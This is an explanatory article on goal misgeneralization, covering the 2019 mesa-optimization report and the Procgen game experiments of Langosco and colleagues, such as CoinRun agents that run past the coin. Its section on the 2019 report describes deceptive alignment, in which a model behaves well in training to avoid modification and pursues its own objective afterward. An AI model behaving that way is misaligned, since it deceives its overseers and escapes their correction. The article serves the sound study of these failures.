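# Goal misgeneralization experiments and their acceptance at machine learning conferences

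## Learned goals, mesa-optimization and what machine learning conferences accept

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it experimentally, in software agents that play simple video games. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues.

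The worry behind the experiments goes back to at least 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might produce a model that runs its own optimization process, towards its own objective. They named this possibility mesa-optimization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that supported the work, has a page for the paper that lists three places to find it: the preprint server arXiv and two online forums, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Hubinger posted it as a series on the AI Alignment Forum on May 31, 2019, under the username evhub.

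So one version of the worry was published at conferences, while the other circulated outside them. No reviews of the 2022 paper have been found, so any explanation of why ICML accepted it must be inferred from the paper, the conference's rules and how similar work was received.

### Reinforcement learning, distribution shift and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its environment (in a video game, the pixels on the screen), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Formally, the reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to raise the expected total reward. Researchers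 usually train the agent on one set of game levels and test it on others to find out whether it has learned to play or has only memorized the training levels. The weights stay fixed during testing. The researchers still add up the score, but it no longer affects what the agent does, so whatever they hoped the reward would teach must already be in the weights.

Test levels often come from the same source as the training levels, but the situations a system encounters outside the laboratory rarely do. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later, and researchers call the later situations out-of-distribution. A common example is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a 2018 study of how recognition software handles new surroundings, showed that such software recognizes cows in Alpine pastures but misses them at the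 seaside. For one photograph of a cow on a beach, it returned "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", each with a confidence of at least 0.97, but did not identify the cow.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that cows in most training photographs stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass does well in training. A network can also report animals that are absent, and one labeled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass here is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the right answer during training but may not do so later. Classifiers vary considerably in how much they rely on such proxies. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested classifiers of farm photographs on small patches that showed mostly background. On OpenSprayer, one of the four datasets with the heaviest reliance on context, they classified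 70.2% of the patches correctly, compared with 93.4% of whole images. On a sugarcane dataset, they classified 16.9% of the patches correctly, where guessing would give 9.1%.

The cow classifier failed even though its training labels were correct, because two different rules fitted the photographs equally well. Similarly, two different goals can fit the rewards an agent receives in training equally well. Langosco and colleagues therefore separate goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification. In reward misspecification, designers write down the wrong reward, and the agent scores highly on it while doing something they did not want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a reward that may be correct.

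It is also easier to tell a lack of ability from a misdirected ability in an agent than in a classifier. When a classifier misses a cow, it is hard to say whether it lacked an ability or applied one to the wrong thing. An agent acts over many steps, so the two failures look different. It may stop acting sensibly altogether, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability generalization failure, or it may skillfully dodge obstacles on its way to the wrong place, as their game agents did. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the agent was trained on, from the behavioral objective, which is the goal that best describes what the agent does. They consider the skilled failure more dangerous because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states.

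### The argument of *Risks from Learned Optimization*

Hubinger and colleagues begin by defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably holds water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search, and the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, training optimizes most image classifiers, but they do not run a search themselves.

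The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, does fit the definition, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and call the criterion it uses to score weights the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is the expected reward. If the trained network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta") and the criterion of its search the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network as a whole, not to a second agent hidden inside it.

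"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives variety in the task as the main reason training would produce a mesa-optimizer. The search for good actions can happen during training, which leaves the model with ready-made rules, or it can happen each time the trained model runs. Ready-made rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. For chess and Go, the best programs of the time combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written tree search, and a network trained without that search would plausibly have had to learn something like it.

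A small model makes the point precise. Suppose the environment consists of N kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a model that applies x bits of search whenever it runs, and the remaining P − f(x) on tuning ready-made rules, which it has to spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

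(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the best x is the one that makes this sum largest. As N grows, the tuned rules get thinner. The search does not, because the model applies all x bits to whichever situation it is in. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so an extra bit of search pays for itself as long as it costs less than N bits of training effort. With ten kinds of situation that is a real constraint, and with a million it hardly is one. Hubinger and colleagues say themselves that the model rests on questionable simplifications. One is that the price of building a searcher does not depend on N.

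"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that pressure toward compression could produce models that search. Training methods tend to favor simple models, and a search procedure can be a short way of encoding a long list of behaviors. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes up less room than a list of every turn through one enormous maze. A training process with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore arrive at the general method even if it used only that one maze.

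The report also discusses reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm. Search takes time while the model runs, so a penalty on running time favors ready-made rules. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so training may never reach a complete search algorithm if a partial one performs no better than none.

If the trained policy does run a search, the objective of that search still need not be the reward, because training selects directly only on behavior. In the report's notation, training picks the weights θ that maximize the expected value of O_base(π_θ), while the policy π_θ is whatever does best by O_mesa, the objective those weights encode. O_mesa affects the reward only through the behavior it produces, so training does not rule out any O_mesa that produces good behavior on the training levels.

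The report's example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in all of these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects other than doors, the agent may go to a door or, just as efficiently, to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of writing a reward that captures what the designers want.

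Hubinger and colleagues expect learned objectives to differ from the reward partly because many objectives agree with it on the training data and far fewer agree with it everywhere. Proxies can also take less computation to pursue. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans care about food, company and the absence of pain. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without working out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy with evolution as an illustration and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

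Training may produce the wrong objective even when the data distinguish it from the right one. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay in the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But a model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes lamplight press the button equally often, so a procedure that selects on behavior cannot distinguish between them.

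In the red-door case, nobody would notice the gap during training because no training maze contains a blue door. Adding some would reveal the gap and give training a chance to correct it. Sometimes, though, a misaligned model behaves well in training because its abilities are limited, and a gain in ability exposes the misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans as long as its model of the world wrongly treats removed dirt as destroyed, but would stop cleaning if that model improved.

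Deceptive alignment is their most worrying case, since varied training might not correct it. It requires a mesa-objective that extends across updates to the weights. The model must also represent the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. Under those conditions, behaving well in training is the plan that scores highest on almost any mesa-objective. The report gives an example on a three-by-three grid, with two training episodes and three later ones. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the mesa-objective counts visits to corner B. An agent that heads for B immediately gets one visit before training replaces its objective. An agent that goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterward gets three visits to B. The report then presents a catastrophe scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano,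 in which many such systems fail at the same time in a world that depends on them.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They deliberately left out experiments. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems, so producing it in 2019 would probably have required an artificial set-up. The result would also have been hard to check, because the field had no general, precise definition of "optimizer" and only limited means of inspecting a network's internals.

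### Claims about the inside of a model and claims about behavior

The steps of this argument need different kinds of evidence. By the report's definition, whether a network runs a search depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs. Its behavioral objective depends instead on what it does, because Hubinger and colleagues define this as the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in this sense, though only the trivial one of doing what a brick does.

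| Step in the argument | What it concerns | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a model that searches | The inside of the model | Finding the search in the network |
| The search has an objective other than the reward | The inside of the model | Finding that objective in the network |
| A proxy matches the reward in training and comes apart from it later | The environments | Comparing training and test situations |
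| The system stays competent and pursues the proxy | Behavior | Running it where proxy and reward differ |
| The model behaves well in training because it predicts modification otherwise | The inside of the model | Behavior alone gives no sign until the behavior changes |

Hubinger and colleagues had already described a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not, but their report treated this as a consequence of internal search. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can also occur in a network that runs no search, and a network that does run one may have the right objective.

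### How the conferences judge papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The three best known general ones are ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The call for papers for ICML 2022 limited submissions to eight pages, plus unlimited references and appendices, and set a deadline of January 27, 2022 (ICML, 2021).

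ICML's *How to be a good meta-reviewer?* (2022) describes the review that followed. Two reviewers, at least one of them experienced, read each paper. If both recommended rejection, a meta-reviewer could propose rejecting the paper at that stage. Every other paper got a third reviewer, who wrote without seeing the earlier reviews. The authors then replied to the criticisms, and the reviewers discussed the paper. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance or rejection and could consult a senior meta-reviewer on doubtful cases. The program chairs made the final decision. Reviewers that year gave written assessments without numerical scores. Other conferences call the meta-reviewer an area chair. NeurIPS's *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2022) make the area chair responsible for the initial decision on acceptance.

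Review at ICML was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The meta-reviewer did not know who the authors were either, though the program chairs did. But ICML allowed authors to post preprints under their own names, so a reviewer who had already seen a paper online might recognize it.

The call was for significant and novel results, theoretical or empirical, to be judged on how objectively the authors had established them, on their potential impact, or on both. ICML's *Review Form* (2022) divided the judgment into novelty, relevance and significance; soundness; quality of writing; and placement in the literature. For soundness, theoretical arguments or experimental results had to support each claim. Even small results could count as significant if they were interesting. ICML's *Reviewer Tutorial* (2022) told reviewers to consider whether some readers in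 the community could plausibly benefit from the paper.

ICML advised meta-reviewers that the evidence a paper needs depends on its type. A potentially transformative idea needs a basic proof of concept, a plausible idea about an established problem needs benchmark results, and a theory paper or position piece needs no experiments. The slide with this advice also includes the line "Ideas are cheap." By this standard, a lack of experiments would not by itself have disqualified a report like that of Hubinger and colleagues, but the report would have had to persuade reviewers by argument alone, using largely its own vocabulary, in eight pages of main text.

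ICML (2020) warned reviewers about a bias against work that is too new for the community to have accepted it, and asked them to avoid dismissive criticism. Yet reviewers also want evidence that a problem is real. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks them what problem a paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims and what it contributes. The guide's example of a good negative review criticizes a submission for never clearly showing that the problem it sets out to solve exists.

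Another objection in that model review is that the submission relies on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected. A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single topic, usually held alongside a main conference. Its own organizers select the papers, generally after lighter review, and the papers usually don't appear in the main proceedings. NeurIPS (2026) describes workshop submissions as a place for ideas that are unfinished or only partly supported.

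By 2026 the main conferences had explicit rules for papers that rely more on argument than on measurement. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook has a category for high-risk, high-reward ideas with preliminary results, although reviewers must still find strong support for the claims. ICML (2026) has a separate review form for position papers and tells reviewers not to comment on whether they agree with the position.

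### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account, alone or together, for the acceptance of the 2022 paper and the absence of the 2019 report from the conferences:

- Langosco and colleagues ran most of their experiments on modified games from Procgen, a benchmark already familiar to reinforcement learning researchers.
- They defined goal misgeneralization by what an agent does, which reviewers could assess without knowing what happens inside the network.
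- They presented it as a form of failure under distribution shift, a problem the field had long recognized.
- David Krueger, an experienced academic at the University of Cambridge, joined after the 2021 preprint and had a large part in the writing.
- The paper dropped the claim, central to the 2019 report, that a trained model may run a search of its own.
- It said less about catastrophe than the 2019 report did, although its introduction does mention human disempowerment.
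- Hubinger and colleagues may never have submitted their report to a conference, in which case no reviewer ever turned it down.

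## The game experiments: how they were designed and what the agents did

The 2019 report on mesa-optimization contained no experiments, but later that year its first author, Evan Hubinger, proposed several in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* that he thought researchers could attempt with existing methods. One, called "Objective unidentifiability", was to train an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those goals call for different behavior. Hubinger was looking for an agent that competently pursued a proxy goal in the new environment and scored badly on the true reward. He wanted to know which proxies models tend to learn, and he thought a clear demonstration could help convince other researchers that inner alignment was a real issue.

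### The proposals by Hubinger and Barnett

On September 23, 2019, Hubinger followed the list with a fuller proposal for the experiment he most wanted to see. In his example, an agent learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the end, and is then tested on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that can only solve small mazes will get lost, while one that learned what Hubinger intended will find the end. Hubinger worried about a third case, in which the agent has learned to solve mazes in general but uses that skill to reach the arrow. He called this an inner alignment failure, and Langosco and colleagues later called it goal misgeneralization.

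Hubinger wanted an environment with many proxies for the reward, preferably ones that arise without the experimenter's help, but obvious enough that researchers could build test levels to separate them. He also wanted a network that could learn a search procedure, because he thought a model without one had no objective that could fail to generalize. Langosco and colleagues kept only the requirement about proxies.

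Matthew Barnett proposed a different game the same year, a few days after one of Hubinger's appeals. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and picks up any key it touches. Any key opens any chest, which earns a reward and uses up both the key and the chest. Barnett proposed training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys, where an agent that focuses on finding keys will keep running into chests along the way. The test mazes would have many keys and few chests, so an agent that still hunted for keys would waste its time. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when the appetite evolved but no longer are.

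Barnett also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. He suggested a test maze much larger than any in training, where collecting many keys would take skill. He would compare the agent with two hand-coded players, one designed to collect keys as efficiently as possible and the other to open chests as efficiently as possible. If the agent played more like the key collector, it had probably learned the proxy. This was a test of the agent's behavior, although Barnett presented the game as a way to create a mesa-optimizer.

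The researchers met through the AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on AI safety projects. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. Langosco and Jacob Pfau modified the games.

### Procgen and the training of the agents

Procgen is a suite of 16 arcade-like games from the AI company OpenAI. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like and reserve some for testing. Normally the training and test levels come from the same generator with the same settings. Langosco and colleagues changed the settings between training and testing, so the test levels were both new and of a different kind.

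The generated levels make the results interpretable. If an agent had practiced on one fixed level and then ran to the coin's old spot after the experimenters moved it, it might only be repeating a memorized series of jumps, and one new obstacle would stop it. Memorized routes are of little use across 100,000 training levels, because enemies and obstacles stand in different places each time. An agent that gets through an unfamiliar level has to respond to what is on the screen, so if it then runs past the coin, a general lack of skill does not explain why.

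The experiments trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. The agent plays for a while, and PPO then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction of its previous value, here 20%, so that one lucky stretch of play doesn't change the policy too much. The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which provides the expectation by estimating how much reward is still to come. Later tests on the critic showed that it and the actor had learned different proxies.

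The agents received only the pixels of the game screen. Their networks had no memory, so each action depended only on the current frame. Unless they note otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. The games ran at their hard setting. One training run took about 30 hours on a V100, a data-center graphics processor, so other groups could repeat the work at modest cost. Langosco and colleagues report in the ICML text that the behavior was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

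### Two conditions for goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn abilities that still work in new surroundings, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not in the test.

Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy almost by definition. An agent that scored well in training must have been pursuing something correlated with the reward there, and if that correlation had held in the test, the agent would have scored well in the test too. The need for diverse training levels comes from experience. When levels vary little, reinforcement learning algorithms tend to memorize sequences of actions, which fail in new situations. This is a capability generalization failure, and it leaves no competent behavior from which to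 infer a goal.

An agent can meet both conditions and still learn the intended objective. According to Langosco and colleagues, the outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one solution when the data allow several. They expect the agent to learn a proxy if the network can detect it more easily than the intended objective, or if the agent encounters it more often than the reward. They also call their conditions weak, meaning that many real tasks meet them, because almost every practical problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

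The experiments met these conditions in four ways.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Goals that earn reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random, reachable place | Get the coin, or move right |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Reach the cheese, or reach the corner |
| Maze with colored shapes | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Reach a line, or reach something yellow |
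| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests, or gather keys and sometimes visit chests |

### CoinRun with the coin in a new place

In CoinRun the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of points, worth 10, and touching it ends the episode. In training the coin always stood at the right end, next to a wall. The standard game puts it there by default, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to arrange this. Rohin Shah and colleagues note this default on *Goal Misgeneralization*, the website for a related 2022 paper.

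The trained agent reliably reached the end of these levels. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as it had in training. In the repeat of this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent reaches the end without the coin and scores zero when the episode runs out of time.

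For their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues also prepared an example of a capability generalization failure in CoinRun. They corrupted the agent's observations by changing the contrast of the image it receives. This agent and the one that misgeneralizes its goal both score badly, so the two failures can be told apart only by how the agents behave.

The team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published for a different purpose. That agent, too, ran right and took the coin only by accident. It had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that changed in the test. Still, the result makes it less likely that the behavior came from some peculiarity of the team's own training.

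In the ICML text, Langosco and colleagues write that the result "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right. A revised text says "suggests", which is better because an agent that had learned to head for the tall, left-facing wall at the end of every level would have behaved the same way. They acknowledge this and reply that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purpose. Their further tests favored "move right" over "move to the wall". Under either description, the agent was competent but mostly wasn't pursuing the coin.

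### The invisible coin

The qualifier "for the most part" is needed because the agent did pick up some coins. But even an agent that wasn't pursuing coins would collect a few, because a coin may happen to lie in its path as it crosses the level from left to right.

To estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would do so if it treated the coin as invisible. This gave them a baseline for complete goal misgeneralization. The trained agent missed the coin less often than the baseline, even when every coin in its training had been at the end of the level, so the coin must have had some influence on it.

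The experiment does not show where this influence came from. Plausibly, it came from training, where the coin and the end wall were both on the screen shortly before every reward. PPO reinforces behavior that leads to reward, and when two features always appear together, it can reinforce responses to both. The network could have learned a strong tendency to run right and a weak tendency to move toward a nearby coin. The weak tendency would make no visible difference in training, where both lead to the same place, and would show up in the test only when the coin was close to the agent's path.

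If that is right, "move right" summarizes the agent's behavior well but incompletely. The baseline also guards against the opposite mistake of treating every coin the agent picked up as evidence that it had learned the intended objective.

### CoinRun with some random coins in training

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. The 2021 preprint used shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, and the chart in the ICML paper extends to 20%. They tested all the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, which showed that it could still play competently. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck. In the ICML version, they measured capability failures on the training levels, where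 the coin was usually at the end, so the two rates cannot be meaningfully added.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and higher rates reduced it further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that is about 2,000 levels. Running right still worked perfectly in the other 98,000, so an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, and less if it hit some of the moved coins by accident. That small loss was enough to redirect most of the agents' behavior toward the coin. The network was evidently able to learn to go after the coin, but in the standard levels doing so earned no more reward than running right.

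Varying the levels therefore helps only if it changes the relation between the coin and the end of the level. The standard training set had 100,000 different layouts, which made the agent competent, but that relation was the same in all of them, so the agent could not learn which of the two features mattered. Changing the relation is an easy remedy for anyone who already suspects the proxy, but someone who has not thought of the coin's position as a clue has no reason to vary it, and adding more standard levels would not fix the problem.

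Shah and colleagues found that an agent could learn to go after the coin without seeing it all over the level in training. Their site, *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. When the coin could be anywhere in the level, this agent went after it and still avoided the obstacles. The evidence on the site consists of videos, some picked by hand and others at random.

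### The maze with the cheese in the corner

The agent in the maze experiments is a mouse. In Procgen's standard Maze game, it learns to find a piece of cheese placed at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues adapted this game to carry out Hubinger's idea. They put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent with the cheese in random places. They created the ambiguity themselves, whereas in CoinRun it was already part of the game.

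The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. This is almost the reverse of the example Hubinger had imagined, in which the designers want the agent to reach the end of the maze but it pursues a visible marker instead. Here the visible object was the intended goal, and the agent went to a location. Both cases show how an agent can learn an unintended goal, but anyone using Hubinger's example to predict which feature the agent would follow would have been wrong.

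In a further test, suggested by David Krueger, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, rather than always in the exact corner. They trained agents with regions from size 1, the original setup, to size 16. With larger regions, going to the corner often left the agent some distance from the cheese. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

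One possible explanation is that the agent heads for the upper right and looks for the cheese only once it gets close. While the region where the cheese is placed is small, this strategy works in every training maze and adds little time. The agent has to learn to recognize cheese, but not to look for it from the other side of the maze, so it would still walk past cheese in the lower left.

CoinRun was easier to correct than the maze. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, and so did varying its position within the last fifth of the level. The 2% result may differ from the maze result because a coin placed anywhere in the level contradicts "run to the end" much more clearly than cheese a few squares from the corner contradicts "go to the corner". But this does not explain well why varying the coin's position within the last fifth also worked, since those coins stayed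 near their usual place. The games also differ in other ways. For example, a CoinRun agent heading for the right end has to pass through the part of the level where the coin is, while a maze agent heading for the corner may never come near the cheese.

### The maze with a choice between color and shape

In both of these games the agent followed a position and neglected an object, which left open what it would do if position offered no clue. Langosco and colleagues then trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. Each object matched the original target in either color or shape, but not both.

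The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102. Langosco and colleagues left out cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. Such cases are hard to avoid because the maze-generating algorithm leaves only one route between any two points. The agent also sometimes got stuck in a corner. Even so, 89% is far from the even split expected of an agent with no preference.

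The 2021 preprint describes the same experiment with different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem, then chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and almost always went to the star. It therefore favored color over shape with both sets of objects, but yellow was the training color both times. The experiments do not show whether another color would have had the same effect, or whether the agent could be taught to go by shape. Training it in mazes with several yellow objects, only one of which earned a reward, would have been one way to find out.

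The agent misgeneralized if its designers wanted it to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things, and the reward during training was the same either way. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the behavior goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines. The experiment does measure an inductive bias, since the agent trained with this combination of network, algorithm and game favored color when given a free choice.

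### Keys and Chests

To build Barnett's game, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game. The number of chests an agent can open in a maze with K keys and C chests is

min(K, C),

because each chest uses up a key. In the training mazes there were twice as many chests as keys, so C = 2K and the limit was K. Every additional key allowed the agent to open another chest. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests, so K = 2C and the limit was C. Half of the keys were useless.

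The agent went out of its way to collect all of the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the upper right of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys and left the remaining chests unopened. It received only pixels as input, so it was never told that the displayed keys were not part of the maze.

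Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this because keys are less sparse than rewards. The agent has to find a key and then a chest to get a reward, so finding a key is an earlier sign of progress.

This result is the hardest of the four to interpret. Collecting surplus keys doesn't lower the total reward if the agent eventually opens every chest. It only delays the reward, and the training algorithm discounts delayed rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of a reward by about 10%. The agent loses more reward when it never reaches the remaining chests. The reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the paper gives only the ratio of keys to chests, not the number of each. If the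 test mazes had fewer chests than the training mazes had keys, even a perfect player would have scored less.

The agent's goal can also be described in more than one way. "Collect every key and then open the chests" accounts for much of the same behavior, and so might a simple habit of going to the nearest object, with a bias toward keys. Barnett's comparison with two hand-coded players would have helped to decide between such descriptions, but Langosco and colleagues instead describe what the agent did and plot its rewards. The most telling observation is that the agent chased the displayed keys, which it already had, because an agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have no use for them.

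Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game with apples and monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. *Goal Misgeneralization* has videos of an agent that trained in 25-step episodes and then played for 200 steps. It kept collecting many shields after all the monsters were gone. An agent trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples. The longer episodes presumably gave it practice in a world without monsters, which the first agent had seldom seen.

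### The objection that training never specified the goal

These agents arguably made no mistake. In every CoinRun training level, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so an agent could learn either goal. The experimenters counted reaching the end as the wrong one because they had intended the coin. A person who had played only those levels might also be unsure which goal was intended. The case for calling the agent's choice a mistake is even weaker in the color-or-shape maze, because Langosco and colleagues themselves leave open which answer is right.

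Hubinger had already warned in 2019 that a demonstration could be too trivial. If researchers make two rewards exactly equivalent in training, he wrote, they should not be surprised when the model generalizes according to the wrong one. He still thought this observation contained a good part of the problem, but he wanted evidence that models also generalize wrongly in environments that nobody has built for the purpose.

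Langosco and colleagues accept the premise of the objection. They write that the relation between states and rewards is underspecified in CoinRun and Maze, which makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behavior. They consider this underspecification the problem itself, rather than a flaw in the demonstration. The designers of CoinRun gave the agent a correct reward, but the agent learned to do something else and did it well. As with the red doors in the 2019 report, nothing in training would have revealed the difference between the intended behavior and what the agent had learned.

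The reply is convincing up to a point. Calling the agent's choice reasonable does not make it safer, and the designers of a real system would be no better off knowing that their training data had permitted the wrong goal. But the objection does weaken a stronger reading of the experiments, in which the agents had information about the intended objective and pursued a different one. The agents had no such information in the original CoinRun, corner and color-or-shape experiments.

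In other experiments, the training data did include some evidence against the proxy. When the cheese's position varied within a region, going to the corner no longer reliably led to the reward, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the CoinRun levels ruled out "move right" as a complete account of the reward. The agents improved greatly, but raising the percentage helped further, so the 2% had not eliminated the failure. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would have earned nothing in training, yet the agent pursued keys it had no use for. Ambiguity is only part of the explanation in these cases, because training can also leave a proxy largely in place when it works well enough.

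CoinRun also comes closest to what Hubinger asked for when he warned against artificial cases. Langosco and colleagues built the corner maze to be ambiguous and chose the proportions of keys and chests on Barnett's advice. But they used the CoinRun training levels unchanged from a benchmark designed to test generalization. Its designers had varied the layout, enemies and obstacles between levels but always put the coin at the end.

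## Whether the agents have goals: the formal definition and the tests inside the agent

A skeptical reviewer could accept every result from the games and still object to the word "goal". The agent is a network that turns an image of the screen into a button press. If "its goal is to move right" adds nothing to "it moves right", then "goal misgeneralization" is just a more alarming name for ordinary failure under distribution shift. If the word refers to something stored inside the network, videos of the agent cannot show that it is there, and the paper would have the same main difficulty as the 2019 report on mesa-optimization. The experimenters needed to define "goal" so that saying an agent has one is a claim about its behavior that could be false.

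### The intentional stance

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the ICML paper, bases its answer on the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting a system described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Any system the observer can predict successfully this way counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (Dennett, *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). The alternative is the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the way the system is built. People generally find the physical stance more useful for planets and the intentional stance more useful for animals.

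Koch and colleagues defined a system as having a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it will do. They allowed that the network might represent the objective internally, but they did not assume that it does. The definition excludes an agent that acts at random, because no goal helps to predict its actions. It also excludes a brick, for the same reason, and so is stricter than the earlier definition by Hubinger and colleagues, under which even a brick had a trivial behavioral objective.

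If the CoinRun agent is trying to reach the right end of the level, it should get past obstacles in arrangements it has never met and leave behind a coin that is out of its way. The hypothesis that it is trying to get the coin leads to the same predictions in training, but to mostly wrong ones in the test. Ascribing a goal to the agent is more than a figure of speech, because the goal can fit or fail to fit the agent's behavior.

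But a goal has to be useful compared with some other description of the agent's behavior, and the preprint did not include that comparison. In CoinRun, "It holds down the right button and jumps when something is in the way" predicts much of the same behavior without mentioning a goal. The maze with the cheese in the corner is better evidence of a goal, because the route to the upper right corner often leads down or to the left for a while. An agent following a simple rule such as "go up or right whenever possible" would get stuck in a dead end.

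### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to make the comparison. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input. They describe an agent by the function it optimizes, and the observer then calculates which output would serve that function best. Every physical system can fit either kind of description, so the observer compares how well each kind predicts the observed behavior, after penalizing each description for its complexity.

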